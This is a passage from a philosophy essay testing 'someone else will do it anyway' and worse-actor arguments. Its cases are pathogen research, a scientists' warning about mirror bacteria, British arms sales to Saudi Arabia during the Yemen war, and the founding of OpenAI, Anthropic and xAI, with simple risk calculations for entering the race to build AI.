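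Scientists in this position often say that someone will publish the result anyway. Suppose that, once the methods are public, the chance of misuse is 1 in 1,000 each year. Publishing now then adds a risk of about 2 in 1,000 if another team would publish in two years, and about 20 in 1,000 if nobody else would publish for twenty. So if the scientists are right that another team would publish soon, the added risk is about nine tenths lower.

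It also removes about nine tenths of the benefit, because vaccine makers would have had the same result two years later. A scientist can't consistently say both that a paper is vital to public health and that publishing it makes no difference. The credit for publishing first doesn't shrink, which gives the scientist a motive to overlook this, much as George's salary did.

The argument is weaker still as a defence of doing the experiment. A virus can escape from any laboratory that holds it, so a second team's experiment adds to the danger from the first. An early announcement also makes others more likely to try, since they now know it can be done. The pause is evidence against the prediction that someone else will do the experiment anyway, because the field was small enough for its leading members to agree to stop for a year.

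American policy has changed several times since then. The government paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses in 2014, and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. In May 2024 it issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.) He also told agencies to suspend funding for such research in the United States at least until the government completed a new policy, due within 120 days.

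The order acts mainly through federal funding, and it asked officials for a separate plan for research funded by other sources. A laboratory abroad that loses an American grant may find another sponsor. That possibility is a reason to seek similar rules elsewhere, but it doesn't oblige the United States to pay for the work in the meantime.

### Declining to make mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that it could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They concluded that nobody should create one without compelling new evidence that it would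 be safe, and they asked funders not to support the attempt. They did not object to making individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines.

Some members of the group were giving up plans of their own. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Her withdrawal made it less likely that another laboratory would carry on, because only a few had the necessary skills and success was probably at least a decade away. She could have argued instead that someone else would do the work anyway.

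It also mattered that they acted as a group. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five laboratories could each make a dangerous organism, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent,

even though each laboratory will probably judge correctly. "Someone else will do it" can thus be true simply because everyone decides alone. It becomes less true if the laboratories agree to be bound by a shared judgement.

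Publishing the warning had the drawback of telling malicious people what to aim for. The group could accept this more easily because nobody could build the organism yet. Waiting would have had drawbacks too, because careers and companies would have come to depend on the work.

When a country gives up a weapons programme, its rival may not follow. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after Nixon ended the American one. But Leitenberg found that almost every line of later Soviet research followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, as Meselson had warned. If the United States had never done that work, the Soviets would have had less to copy.

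A government would also have less to gain from mirror bacteria than the Soviet Union expected from its weapons. If the scientists are right, the bacteria would threaten the country that released them as much as any other. A state that suspected a rival of making mirror bacteria would have good reason to demand inspections and study treatments. Making its own bacteria would not protect the state, and would add a second place from which they could escape.

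## British arms sales to Saudi Arabia

British ministers have defended weapons sales to Saudi Arabia partly on the assumption that another seller was always ready to replace Britain. The biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria, by contrast, could reasonably hope that nobody would take their place for years.

In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in support of its president, Abd-Rabbu Mansour Hadi, whom Houthi rebels had driven from the capital. Saudi pilots flew British-supplied Typhoon and Tornado jets and dropped British and American bombs. Their airstrikes hit homes, markets, mosques, schools and hospitals. According to a UN report of September 2020, the war had directly killed at least 7,825 civilians, including 2,138 children. The UN had earlier attributed the vast majority of civilian casualties to the coalition.

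British ministers defended arms sales partly by arguing that the buyer would otherwise go elsewhere. In 2017 Michael Fallon, the defence secretary, urged MPs to stop criticising Saudi Arabia because this could jeopardise a sale of fighter planes. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, made the argument more bluntly in 2014, after Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. He said, "They could buy CS gas from the US."

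The other defence was that arms sales gave Britain influence. Jeremy Hunt, foreign secretary in 2019, wrote that halting exports would "surrender our influence and make ourselves irrelevant" to events in Yemen. Officials said Britain was helping the Saudis comply with the laws of war.

### Licences since 2019

Under British rules, ministers must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the weapons in a serious violation of humanitarian law. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had not assessed whether past coalition strikes broke that law. The government stopped issuing new licences while it made the assessment. It resumed licensing in July 2020, saying that any violations had been isolated incidents. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, which had brought the first case, challenged this decision too, and the High Court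 rejected its claim in June 2023. The judges asked whether ministers had decided lawfully and rationally, so their ruling doesn't show that the strikes were lawful or that Britain was right to sell.

By then a truce in April 2022 had ended most of the coalition's bombing. Other sellers also came back. Germany had halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, but dropped its objection to new Typhoon sales in January 2024. The United States suspended sales of offensive weapons in 2021 and resumed them in August 2024. In November 2025 President Trump said the United States would sell Saudi Arabia its most advanced export fighter, the F-35. At the start of 2026, Britain had no ban on arms sales to Saudi Arabia and faced stronger competition for them than in 2021.

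### Jim and the jellybeans

In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the political philosopher James Christensen calls the first defence the inconsequence argument. It is the replacement argument applied to weapons, and it appeals most to consequentialists.

The argument can also tempt people who believe in constraints. Many of them think that Jim, in Williams's example, may shoot one captive to save the other nineteen, but that he may not save the captives by shooting someone in a neighbouring village whom the soldiers had no plans to kill. So it seems to matter to them that the captive would die whatever Jim did.

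In a variant by Victor Tadros, a philosopher of law, there is just one villager, whom the soldier is about to kill. The soldier offers Jim some jellybeans, which nobody else would eat, to do the killing for him. If Jim accepts, the villager is no worse off, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him, and few people will disagree. A government that sells weapons for profit on the grounds that somebody else would sell them seems to be in much the same position as Jim.

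Christensen points out that Jim has to kill the villager to get his jellybeans, whereas an exporter gets paid even if nobody fires the weapons. If rebels blew up the whole shipment on arrival, the exporter's plan would still have succeeded. This difference matters less in a long war, because an air force reorders bombs as it drops them, and a seller that hopes for repeat orders gains from their use.

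Christensen also sketches an objection based on respect. A funeral director profits from a death by helping the bereaved. An arms exporter who relies on the inconsequence argument profits because the victims are at the mercy of a brutal government with several willing suppliers, and does nothing to help them. A strict consequentialist would not be persuaded by this objection, so he looks for replies that a consequentialist would have to accept.

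### What an exporter would have to know

A minister who says a sale makes no difference may be talking about what happened or about what was likely beforehand. Christensen calls these the retrospective and prospective versions of the argument.

The retrospective version excuses too much. Suppose a minister sees strong evidence that no other country is offering the same weapons in the same quantity at the same price. She approves the sale anyway, and it later turns out that another country was offering them. The sale made no difference, but she had good reason to expect that it would. Now suppose there was strong evidence that another country was offering the weapons, but she approved the sale without looking at it. She was right only by luck, and the people who might have been harmed by her mistake had no say.

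Christensen thinks she should have started from a presumption that weapons make a difference. People buy a pizza or a novel for its effect on themselves, but they buy weapons to affect others, and are unlikely to pay for weapons they expect to have no effect. They also usually choose a supplier because it is cheaper or better than the rest. The first reason shows only that it matters whether a government has weapons, but the second bears directly on the inconsequence argument. If Saudi Arabia chose British bombs over French ones, it presumably expected to get something France would not have provided.

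Under the prospective version, a sale is permissible if the seller has good evidence that it is unlikely to make a difference. A minister would need to know how much the buyer wants and when, how much other suppliers can deliver by then, what they charge, and whether their governments might refuse. Britain sometimes issues open licences, which have no limit on quantity and no record of value, so it doesn't know how much it has allowed its companies to sell and can't know that the sales made no difference. It issued one for riot-control equipment to Hong Kong in 2015.

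The most important of these questions concerns price. Christensen, in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, argues that each extra seller tends to drive prices down, which lets an oppressive government buy more. If a government has £1 billion to spend on bombs and the only seller charges £50,000 each, it can buy 20,000. If Britain enters the market and the price falls to £40,000, it can buy 25,000. When Britain wins the whole contract, 20,000 of its bombs are substitutive, because they replace the rival's, and 5,000 are additive. The government could also buy the extra 5,000 if the rival matched Britain's price and kept the contract, so even an unsuccessful offer can do harm.

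This example assumes that the buyer wants as many bombs as it can afford. The buyer might instead purchase the number it had planned and spend the savings on something else, possibly something useful to its citizens. Christensen also admits that lower prices would reduce what Russia and China earn from their own arms exports. But a minister who relies on the inconsequence argument has to know how the buyer would use its savings and how much Russia and China would lose, not just that other countries sell tear gas.

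### Offers that add to the harm

Christensen's other reply applies even if a British sale puts no extra bombs in Saudi hands. Some exporters would sell only if the sale was unlikely to make a difference, while others would sell regardless. The people being bombed can't tell which kind of exporter sold the bombs and have little reason to assume it was the first. They may reasonably conclude that their lives don't matter to the seller. He calls this an expressed harm. It depends on how victims reasonably interpret the seller's attitude, even if they are mistaken. It occurs only if they experience it, so a consequentialist who cares about people's welfare has to count it.

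An innocent person can often correct such an impression. In one of Christensen's examples, Carol's church friends have made homophobic remarks to a new colleague, Fay. Carol then declines Fay's birthday invitation because of a holiday, and Fay takes this as a snub. Carol can apologise, explain, and suggest another day. An arms exporter would have to do something more costly to be believed, such as giving a large share of the profits to the buyer's victims.

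Expressed harms matter to the inconsequence argument because one seller's harm doesn't take the place of another's. If Saudi Arabia buys a set of jets from Britain, it won't buy the same set from France, but both countries can offer the jets at once. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, a summary for general readers, Christensen writes that each offer and each invitation to an arms fair is an additional insult. London hosts an arms fair every two years, and the government has invited Saudi Arabia and Bahrain in the past.

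This is a good answer to someone who claims that a sale does no additional harm, but the harm may be small. Many Yemenis will never hear of a trade fair in London, and those who do may mind the tenth offer less than the first. Christensen assumes that the sale brings no additional benefits, and he accepts that such benefits could outweigh an insult. British jobs might do so on a strict count. A much more serious objection is that a lower price lets the buyer afford more bombs.

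### Anne's gun

Hunt needed a different argument because he claimed a benefit for Yemenis. In *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, Christensen begins by asking what would happen if Britain refused to sell. Critics of the sales often assume that Saudi Arabia could no longer fight as hard. Hunt assumes in his article that it would fight on with nobody to restrain it. Fallon's remark suggests that another country would supply the weapons and gain the influence that went with them. Christensen finds this last outcome the most plausible.

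If so, Britain must restrain the Saudis more than its replacement would, which makes this a worse-actor argument. Britain would then be engaged in what Christensen calls *substitution intervention*, in which a state puts its own weapons, troops or influence in place of someone else's. He thinks this can do some good even in an unjust war. Syrian rebels, for example, used homemade catapults to hurl explosives. More accurate weapons might have spared some of the people nearby, though they would also have made the rebels better at fighting.

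In his clearest case for such an intervention, a terrorist is running towards the middle of a crowded market to blow himself up. Anne and Ben can't shoot him, but either can throw a gun to Chris, who can. Both guns are so inaccurate that shooting would probably harm too many bystanders to be justified, but Chris will shoot with whichever gun he gets. Anne throws him her gun, which is more accurate than Ben's. She has good reason to think that Ben will throw his if, and only if, she doesn't throw hers, and that shooting Chris or Ben to stop them would do more harm.

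Christensen thinks Anne acts permissibly and has a lesser-evil justification. Her justification is stronger because the bystanders she endangers were already in danger from Ben's gun. Her choice may change who gets hit, perhaps because Chris fires a moment sooner, but it lowers the risk to each bystander beforehand. George couldn't claim that his choice lowers the risk to each person his weapons might kill.

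### An unknown replacement

Unlike Anne, who knows who will act if she doesn't and how much worse his gun is, Britain doesn't know which country would replace it or how that country would use its influence. Christensen thinks ministers bear the burden of proof rather than getting the benefit of the doubt, because arming a government that bombs civilians is presumptively wrong. Britain may also be keeping out a seller that would have done better.

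He uses France and Australia as examples, and some invented figures show how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose that British advisers prevent 10 of every 100 civilian deaths the coalition would otherwise cause, that French advisers would prevent 5, and that Australian ones would prevent 25. If France is certain to be the replacement, Britain saves 5 lives in every 100. If there is a 25 percent chance that it would be Australia, the replacement would prevent

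0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 25 = 10

deaths on average, exactly as many as Britain. Britain would then do no good on average, even though it would outperform the most likely replacement.

Christensen allows that it may be unreasonable to expect Britain to prove it hasn't made matters worse, but he holds that it must at least show it hasn't run an unduly large risk of doing so. He also thinks Britain could make a reasonable start on gathering the evidence. Few countries make the relevant weapons, and several already sell to Saudi Arabia, so officials can study how those sellers behave.

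### Costs to deduct

Even if Britain would restrain the Saudis more than the seller that replaced it, Britain has to subtract the harm its own sales do from the benefit of that restraint. Christensen discusses four such harms. One is the effect on the price and quantity of arms, which also applies to the inconsequence argument.

By continuing to sell, Britain also gives up the chance to join countries such as Germany and Denmark in pressing others to stop. Some never would, but with fewer sellers prices would rise. Britain could also obstruct its partners' sales, because companies in Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain make the Typhoon fighter together. When Germany halted its exports, British politicians complained that BAE Systems, the British partner, would be unable to fulfil its Saudi contracts. Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent in 2018 to buy 48 more Typhoons but had still not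 placed a firm order seven years later, probably in part because of the German veto. But a buyer that can't get one fighter may look for another. In 2023 Saudi Arabia reportedly asked France for a price on 54 Rafale jets.

The third harm is to the Arms Trade Treaty, which came into force in 2014 and which Britain has ratified. Christensen thinks the sales probably violate the treaty and weaken a young system of rules. The High Court's 2023 ruling makes it harder to argue that the sales are illegal, at least in Britain. But a sale that a court allows can still damage the treaty if other governments conclude that joining it changes very little. Christensen lists China among the powerful exporters outside the treaty, but China joined in 2020, which suggests that the treaty is worth protecting.

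Finally, the sales may embolden Saudi Arabia. Germany and Denmark stopped selling after Khashoggi's murder, but Britain continued, which signalled to the Saudis and similar governments that they could expect few consequences. The likely replacements for Britain were already selling to Saudi Arabia, so Britain's sales reinforced a signal those countries were already sending. This weakens the defence a minister might offer, that a replacement would have sent the same signal.

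Britain therefore has to do more good than its replacement would have done, by enough to make up for these drawbacks. Christensen thinks it may have to do more, because people who can rescue someone from severe harm without unreasonable sacrifice must do so, and someone with a boat can save more drowning people than someone on the bank. If weapons sales give Britain influence over where the bombs fall, it has to keep using that influence until the sacrifice becomes unreasonable, even after it has done slightly better than France would have. Wisor's duties for George would also imply that a seller who truly wants to keep out worse sellers should support rules that bind all sellers.

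Christensen concludes that the influence defence fails. British influence would have to do a lot of good to outweigh the harms of the sales, and that good is hard to find, because the Saudis went on waging what he calls a vicious war. He infers that Britain either had little influence or wasted it. This inference isn't conclusive, since the bombing might have been even worse without British advice. But if the burden of proof is on Britain, ministers need evidence of particular strikes that its advisers prevented or changed, not just general statements about supporting compliance. Christensen leaves open whether the sales could be justified on other grounds, such as helping to restore Yemen's government or to contain Iran, though he doubts it.

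### Complicity without making a difference

If France would have delivered identical bombs on the same day, Britain may seem to have played no part in what Saudi pilots did with the British ones. Whether that is right depends on what complicity requires.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin hold that complicity requires a causal contribution to the wrong. On their account, as Katz describes it in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (2023), a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrong and knows or should know that she is doing so. She must then justify her contribution, though she may be able to do so.

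The contribution can be enough without being decisive if it is "potentially essential", meaning that it would have made the difference if events had gone differently, as they easily could have. Katz imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at the same man. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single thrower changed the outcome, but any one of them would have if exactly nine others had hit him. Parfit would condemn the throwers because together they killed the man, whereas Lepora and Goodin can hold each thrower responsible for his own contribution.

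Katz writes mainly about shoppers, such as a woman who buys a dress made by child slaves from a chain with a million other customers. He thinks she is complicit but contributes so little that it is hard to say how wrong her purchase is. This does little to excuse Britain, which was one of a handful of suppliers of combat aircraft and also supplied some of the bombs that were dropped.

The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, goes further and argues that an accomplice must make a difference, through the person who commits the wrong. If a man lends a burglar tools that don't help, he has tried to be an accomplice and failed. If the tools do help, he is complicit even if the burglar could have got in without them.

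Gardner discusses an arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. It is not obvious what difference the dealer has made, because he has added his own sale and removed a competitor's. He can't treat the two as cancelling out, because he has to answer for his own sale in a way that he doesn't have to answer for a competitor's. He may cite the competitor's sale to justify his own only if he sold in order to prevent it. Most dealers sell for the money, so they can't use this justification.

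On this view, a government that licensed the sales to protect jobs could not later defend them by saying that it had kept out a less scrupulous seller. That requirement seems too strict as a test of whether the sales were permissible, since a Yemeni family whose house the pilots spared would be just as safe whatever Britain's motive. Like Wisor's duties, the requirement is more useful for checking whether the seller is sincere.

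Christopher Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, rejects Gardner's requirement. He argues that people typically help or encourage wrongs that would have happened anyway, or that had several causes whose separate effects nobody can isolate. He therefore requires only that the help in a particular case could have had an effect. In earlier work, according to Katz, Kutz holds each airman who bombed Dresden in 1945 responsible for the destruction, although no single airman changed the result, because each shared the aim of bombing the city and acted to further it. This includes an airman who opposed the raid but flew to avoid a dishonourable discharge.

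A company that only wants to be paid doesn't clearly share the Saudi aim, just as Katz's shopper doesn't share the chain's aim. British officers who work alongside Saudi commanders come closer to sharing it. This is a problem for Hunt's defence, because the more closely Britain works with the Saudi air force to gain influence, the more it takes part in the bombing.

All these writers could agree that Britain contributed to the strikes in which Saudi pilots used British bombs. They might disagree about a bomb that stayed in a warehouse until the truce. On Gardner's view, supplying that bomb would be a failed attempt to assist, unless having it in reserve helped the Saudis in some other way. Kutz could still count its supplier as an accomplice. Neither view settles whether the sale was permissible, since Anne seems right to throw her gun even though doing so contributes to a wrongful shooting.

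### What buyers do when a seller refuses

In *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, examines what happened when the United States stopped selling arms to two of its customers. It argues that switching suppliers is often slow and expensive. An aircraft from a new supplier needs its own spare parts, maintenance crews and training, and may not work with the equipment a country already has. The old supplier may also stop servicing what it sold. Small arms are much easier to replace, because many countries make them.

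Pakistan's case comes closest to confirming the slogan. The United States repeatedly suspended aid and arms sales to Pakistan, most notably over its nuclear weapons programme and military coups. Pakistan bought almost nothing from the Soviet Union, but its purchases from China rose sharply during the suspensions. During the Cold War, China supplied mostly simpler weapons that could not replace American ones. It now sells Pakistan much more advanced equipment, and the two countries make fighter jets together. Even so, Pakistan has made some narrow concessions to Washington to keep its American F-16s flying.

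When Turkey could not buy from the United States, it mostly turned to other NATO members, which sometimes imposed restrictions too. It did buy a Russian air defence system, and the United States responded by expelling it from the F-35 programme. Turkey then held off activating the Russian system and kept pressing the United States for more F-16s. An American embargo from 1975 to 1978 had also encouraged Turkey to build its own arms industry, and imports have since fallen from 70 to 30 percent of its equipment. In October 2025, two years after the Stimson Center's study, Turkey agreed to buy 20 Typhoons from Britain. It did eventually find another seller of fighters, but this took six years from its expulsion and the seller was an American ally.

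Two cases can't establish how often replacement happens. The Stimson Center describes its study as a short overview based on desk research and a few interviews, and calls for a larger statistical test. The study didn't examine Saudi Arabia, which is richer than Pakistan and could more easily afford to switch suppliers. But the Saudi air force relies heavily on American and British aircraft, and France could not have replaced them in the middle of a war. A British refusal to supply bombs might have made little difference if the United States had supplied them within weeks. A refusal to supply Typhoon parts and technicians could have grounded aircraft for much longer, which matters because most of the bombing took place within about seven years.

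The Stimson Center also notes a tension between the two defences that ministers used. A supplier has leverage only if the buyer would find it costly to go elsewhere. If switching would cost Saudi Arabia £1 billion, for example, it might accept British conditions that it considered less of a burden. Ministers therefore weaken their claim to have influence whenever they stress how easily the Saudis could replace Britain. Fallon's request to MPs in 2017 suggests that the sales were also giving Saudi Arabia some influence over Britain.

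## Founding AI companies because someone worse might build it first

Since 2015, several people have founded AI companies because they expected an existing company to build powerful AI first and handle it badly. When British ministers said that Saudi Arabia could buy its weapons elsewhere, Britain and its competitors were already selling arms. The AI founders were instead deciding whether to enter a market, so they had to show that one more developer would make the world safer.

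On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. In the longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman suggests a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

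The email doesn't explain what Google would do wrong, but Musk gave a reason in 2026 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he described a 2015 conversation in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk said that Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future, and that this was why OpenAI existed. Musk was running a competitor to OpenAI as well as suing it, so he had an interest in how the jury saw its origins. Even if Page did say it, the remark is only weak evidence of what Google would have done. The evidence that Google meant to build powerful AI was much stronger, since it had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

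Altman did plan some safeguards. In a November 2015 email to Musk, which OpenAI later published, he wrote that the bylaws would require board consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI announced its founding the following month.

### From Google to OpenAI to the next company

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The company gives its reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to build AI a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

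The case for founding Anthropic depends heavily on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. Anthropic's models give its competitors a reason to hurry, so the company can help make that premise true.

Musk started xAI in March 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI. That same month he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. When he presented the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He had accused OpenAI of training its models to be politically correct, and argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be safer because it would find humans interesting. This isn't very reassuring, since people can harm what they find interesting, as biologists do when they dissect mice. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a safeguard against Google, and now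 he was using OpenAI as a reason to found another company.

None of the companies that these founders feared shut down when the new one arrived, so each founding increased the number of companies building AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out its own chatbot and combined its two main AI laboratories. OpenAI carried on after Anthropic's founders left, and both carried on after Musk started xAI.

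The new companies did keep researchers from their rivals to some extent, because a researcher who works for Anthropic isn't working for OpenAI. If Altman had hired most of the 50 best researchers in 2015, Google might have slowed down. But higher pay also draws new people into a field, and new companies bring new money. Fortune (2024) quotes emails in which Musk objected to an initial plan to raise $100 million. He wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In another email he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He was trying to match Google's spending, and his plan would not have reduced it.

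The blogger Scott Alexander is less inclined to blame these companies. He imagines that nobody who cared about making AI safe had founded one. Computing would still have become cheaper, and he notes that training an equivalent of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, now costs about $20. He thinks someone else would eventually have built such a model if OpenAI hadn't. He concedes that the cost may be this low partly because of progress OpenAI spurred.

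Alexander is probably right that someone would eventually have built the technology. But "eventually" could mean 2020 or 2030, and ten more years of research and lawmaking might have made it much less dangerous when it arrived. A founder's decision therefore matters even if it only brings the date forward.

### Who would control OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more money than donors would give, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk was the largest backer and thought his share should reflect that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also wanted to be chief executive.

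That September two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk their objections, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and wrote that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. They told Musk it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", especially when they could create a structure that avoided the possibility.

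Musk could have used a worse-actor argument here, saying that if one man was going to control AGI, it was better for that man to be him than Hassabis. Brockman and Sutskever thought nobody had to be a dictator. Their view denies the argument's premise that the agent has no better option, without claiming that Musk would be worse than Hassabis.

Their email separates founding a second developer from putting it under one man's control. The fear of Hassabis gave some support to founding a competitor to DeepMind, but almost none to sole control, because a company with divided control could compete too. Musk might have replied that a divided company decides slowly and would lose the race. He would have needed evidence for that, and Hassabis could have used the same argument to defend taking sole control of DeepMind.

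Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that he didn't want to control the final AGI. They answered that the negotiations had shown how much absolute control mattered to him, and they worried that he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk himself feared Hassabis because of what Hassabis *could* do. If Musk wanted to be judged by his intentions instead, he should have judged Hassabis the same way.

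OpenAI published its account of these events as a party to the lawsuit, and outside witnesses also have interests. Fortune (2026) quotes Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, as saying that Musk broke a promise of a billion dollars "because he wanted to be in control, as far as I can tell". The emails are better evidence than either side's recollections because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit. Musk left OpenAI in 2018, and at xAI he has the control that Brockman and Sutskever didn't want him to have at OpenAI.

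Brockman and Sutskever had doubts about Altman as well. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Musk had once told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They had disagreed, because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual. The employees' threat to leave did prove powerful, but they used it to bring back a chief executive. OpenAI had refused to give Musk formal control, yet its board couldn't make Altman's dismissal last. Brockman and Sutskever were still right to object to Musk's plan, but designing a structure that prevents one-man control is harder than their email implied.

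### The case for taking part

The best argument for a careful company holds even if it doesn't beat its competitors. Anthropic says that commercial success lets it do research on frontier models (the most capable general AI systems) and gives it more influence over government policy and industry norms.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this case in more detail. At the end of October 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists things that a frontier developer is unusually well placed to do: study its own models, share what it learns about making them safe, publish demonstrations of alarming behaviour, set an example of good practice, and support suitable regulation or pauses. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He thinks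 their value outweighs the company's role in speeding up the race, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He also warns that imagining the world without Anthropic means imagining what its staff would be doing instead.

Some of this good could reach people whichever company finishes first. If Anthropic publishes a technique that makes models easier to control, Google can use it too. But only the good that wouldn't have happened without the company counts as a reason to found it. Researchers at OpenAI and Google also work on safety, and outsiders can do some of the same research if a developer gives them access to its models. The company's example is valuable only if others follow it when doing so is expensive.

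Critics dispute Anthropic's influence on the rules. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses the company of lobbying against regulation and mostly failing to support SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models. The full record is more mixed. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a narrower California law that requires developers to publish their safety plans. Wisor's test of sincerity requires more, because if a company builds dangerous technology only because others would, it should welcome a rule that stops everyone.

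Carlsmith himself distrusts any account of Anthropic's good influence that depends on the company making commercially crippling sacrifices. A developer can publish research fairly cheaply, but abandoning its best product, which could matter more in an emergency, would be expensive.

A person can also join a company without believing that its existence is good for the world. Carlsmith says that a new employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, so if the organisation does harm, the employee probably does too. But particular jobs can be exceptions, and he believes that some safety researchers he knows are right to work at companies he thinks are worse than Anthropic. George could be useful in the weapons laboratory only by slowing the work down, whereas a safety researcher can do good by working as hard as possible, although the results may also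 make the product easier to sell.

Carlsmith has also been able to criticise his employer publicly, which George probably couldn't have done. In the essay, which he showed to Anthropic before publishing, he gives AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future and says that Anthropic might cause this or play an important part in it. He then wrote significant parts of the company's constitution, which includes a milder version of his criticism, that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

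Anthropic writes of its own part in this, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." Someone who uses a worse-actor argument is right to say this, because the argument is meant to justify an act, and the person who acts still has to answer for it. It is less clear what taking responsibility would involve. Wisor suggested that George might give part of his salary to survivors of war, but nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed everyone.

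Shares in an AI company create another problem because, like George's salary, they give an employee a motive to believe what is convenient. A reader of Carlsmith's essay asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value, but he admitted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

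### Calculating the effect of entry

Suppose that existing developers will certainly build a very powerful system, and that there is a 20 percent chance it causes a catastrophe. A more careful company could build one with a 10 percent risk. If it enters the race, it has a 25 percent chance of finishing first. If only the first system matters, the overall risk becomes

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 20 = 17.5 percent.

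Entry therefore saves 2.5 percentage points, which is a very large benefit when everyone's life is at stake.

But entry may also make every developer less careful. Let *R* be the rivals' risk, *E* the entrant's, *w* the entrant's chance of finishing first, and *m* the factor by which one more competitor multiplies everyone's risk. Entry reduces the danger only if

*m*(*wE* + (1 − *w*)*R*) < *R*.

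With these numbers, entry reduces the overall risk only if *m* is below 20/17.5, or about 1.14. The benefit disappears if the extra competition raises everyone's risk by about one seventh, which would take the entrant's own risk from 10 percent to about 11.4 and its rivals' from 20 to about 22.9. The entrant would still pose half as much risk as its rivals, but its entry would not have made humanity safer. A critic can therefore accept everything the founders say about their own good character and still object that entry speeds up the race.

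Google's reaction to ChatGPT is some evidence that developers have influenced each other in this way. Carlsmith also acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers have helped to accelerate AI, citing Dario Amodei's work on OpenAI's early GPT models. But nobody has measured *m*, and it could be below 1 if the entrant's research and example make its rivals safer. If shared research lowered the rivals' risk from 20 percent to 18 percent and nobody sped up, the overall risk would fall to 16 percent.

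The assumption that only the first system matters also deserves scrutiny. After a careful company finishes first, a less careful one may go ahead and build its own. Suppose that the rivals always do so, with the same 20 percent risk, unless a catastrophe has already happened. When the entrant finishes first, the combined risk is then

10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 percent,

and the overall risk with entry is

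0.25 × 28 + 0.75 × 20 = 22 percent.

That is worse than the 20 percent the world faced without the entrant, even if nobody hurries. This assumes, in the entrant's favor, that it gives up if it loses. The benefit disappears once the chance that a rival goes ahead is above about 56 percent. A company that finishes first would therefore have to use its lead to prevent the rival's system or make it safer. It might persuade governments to regulate, or have its own AI guard against other systems. If it instead dominated everyone else, it would revive the fear of dictatorship that helped motivate OpenAI's founding.

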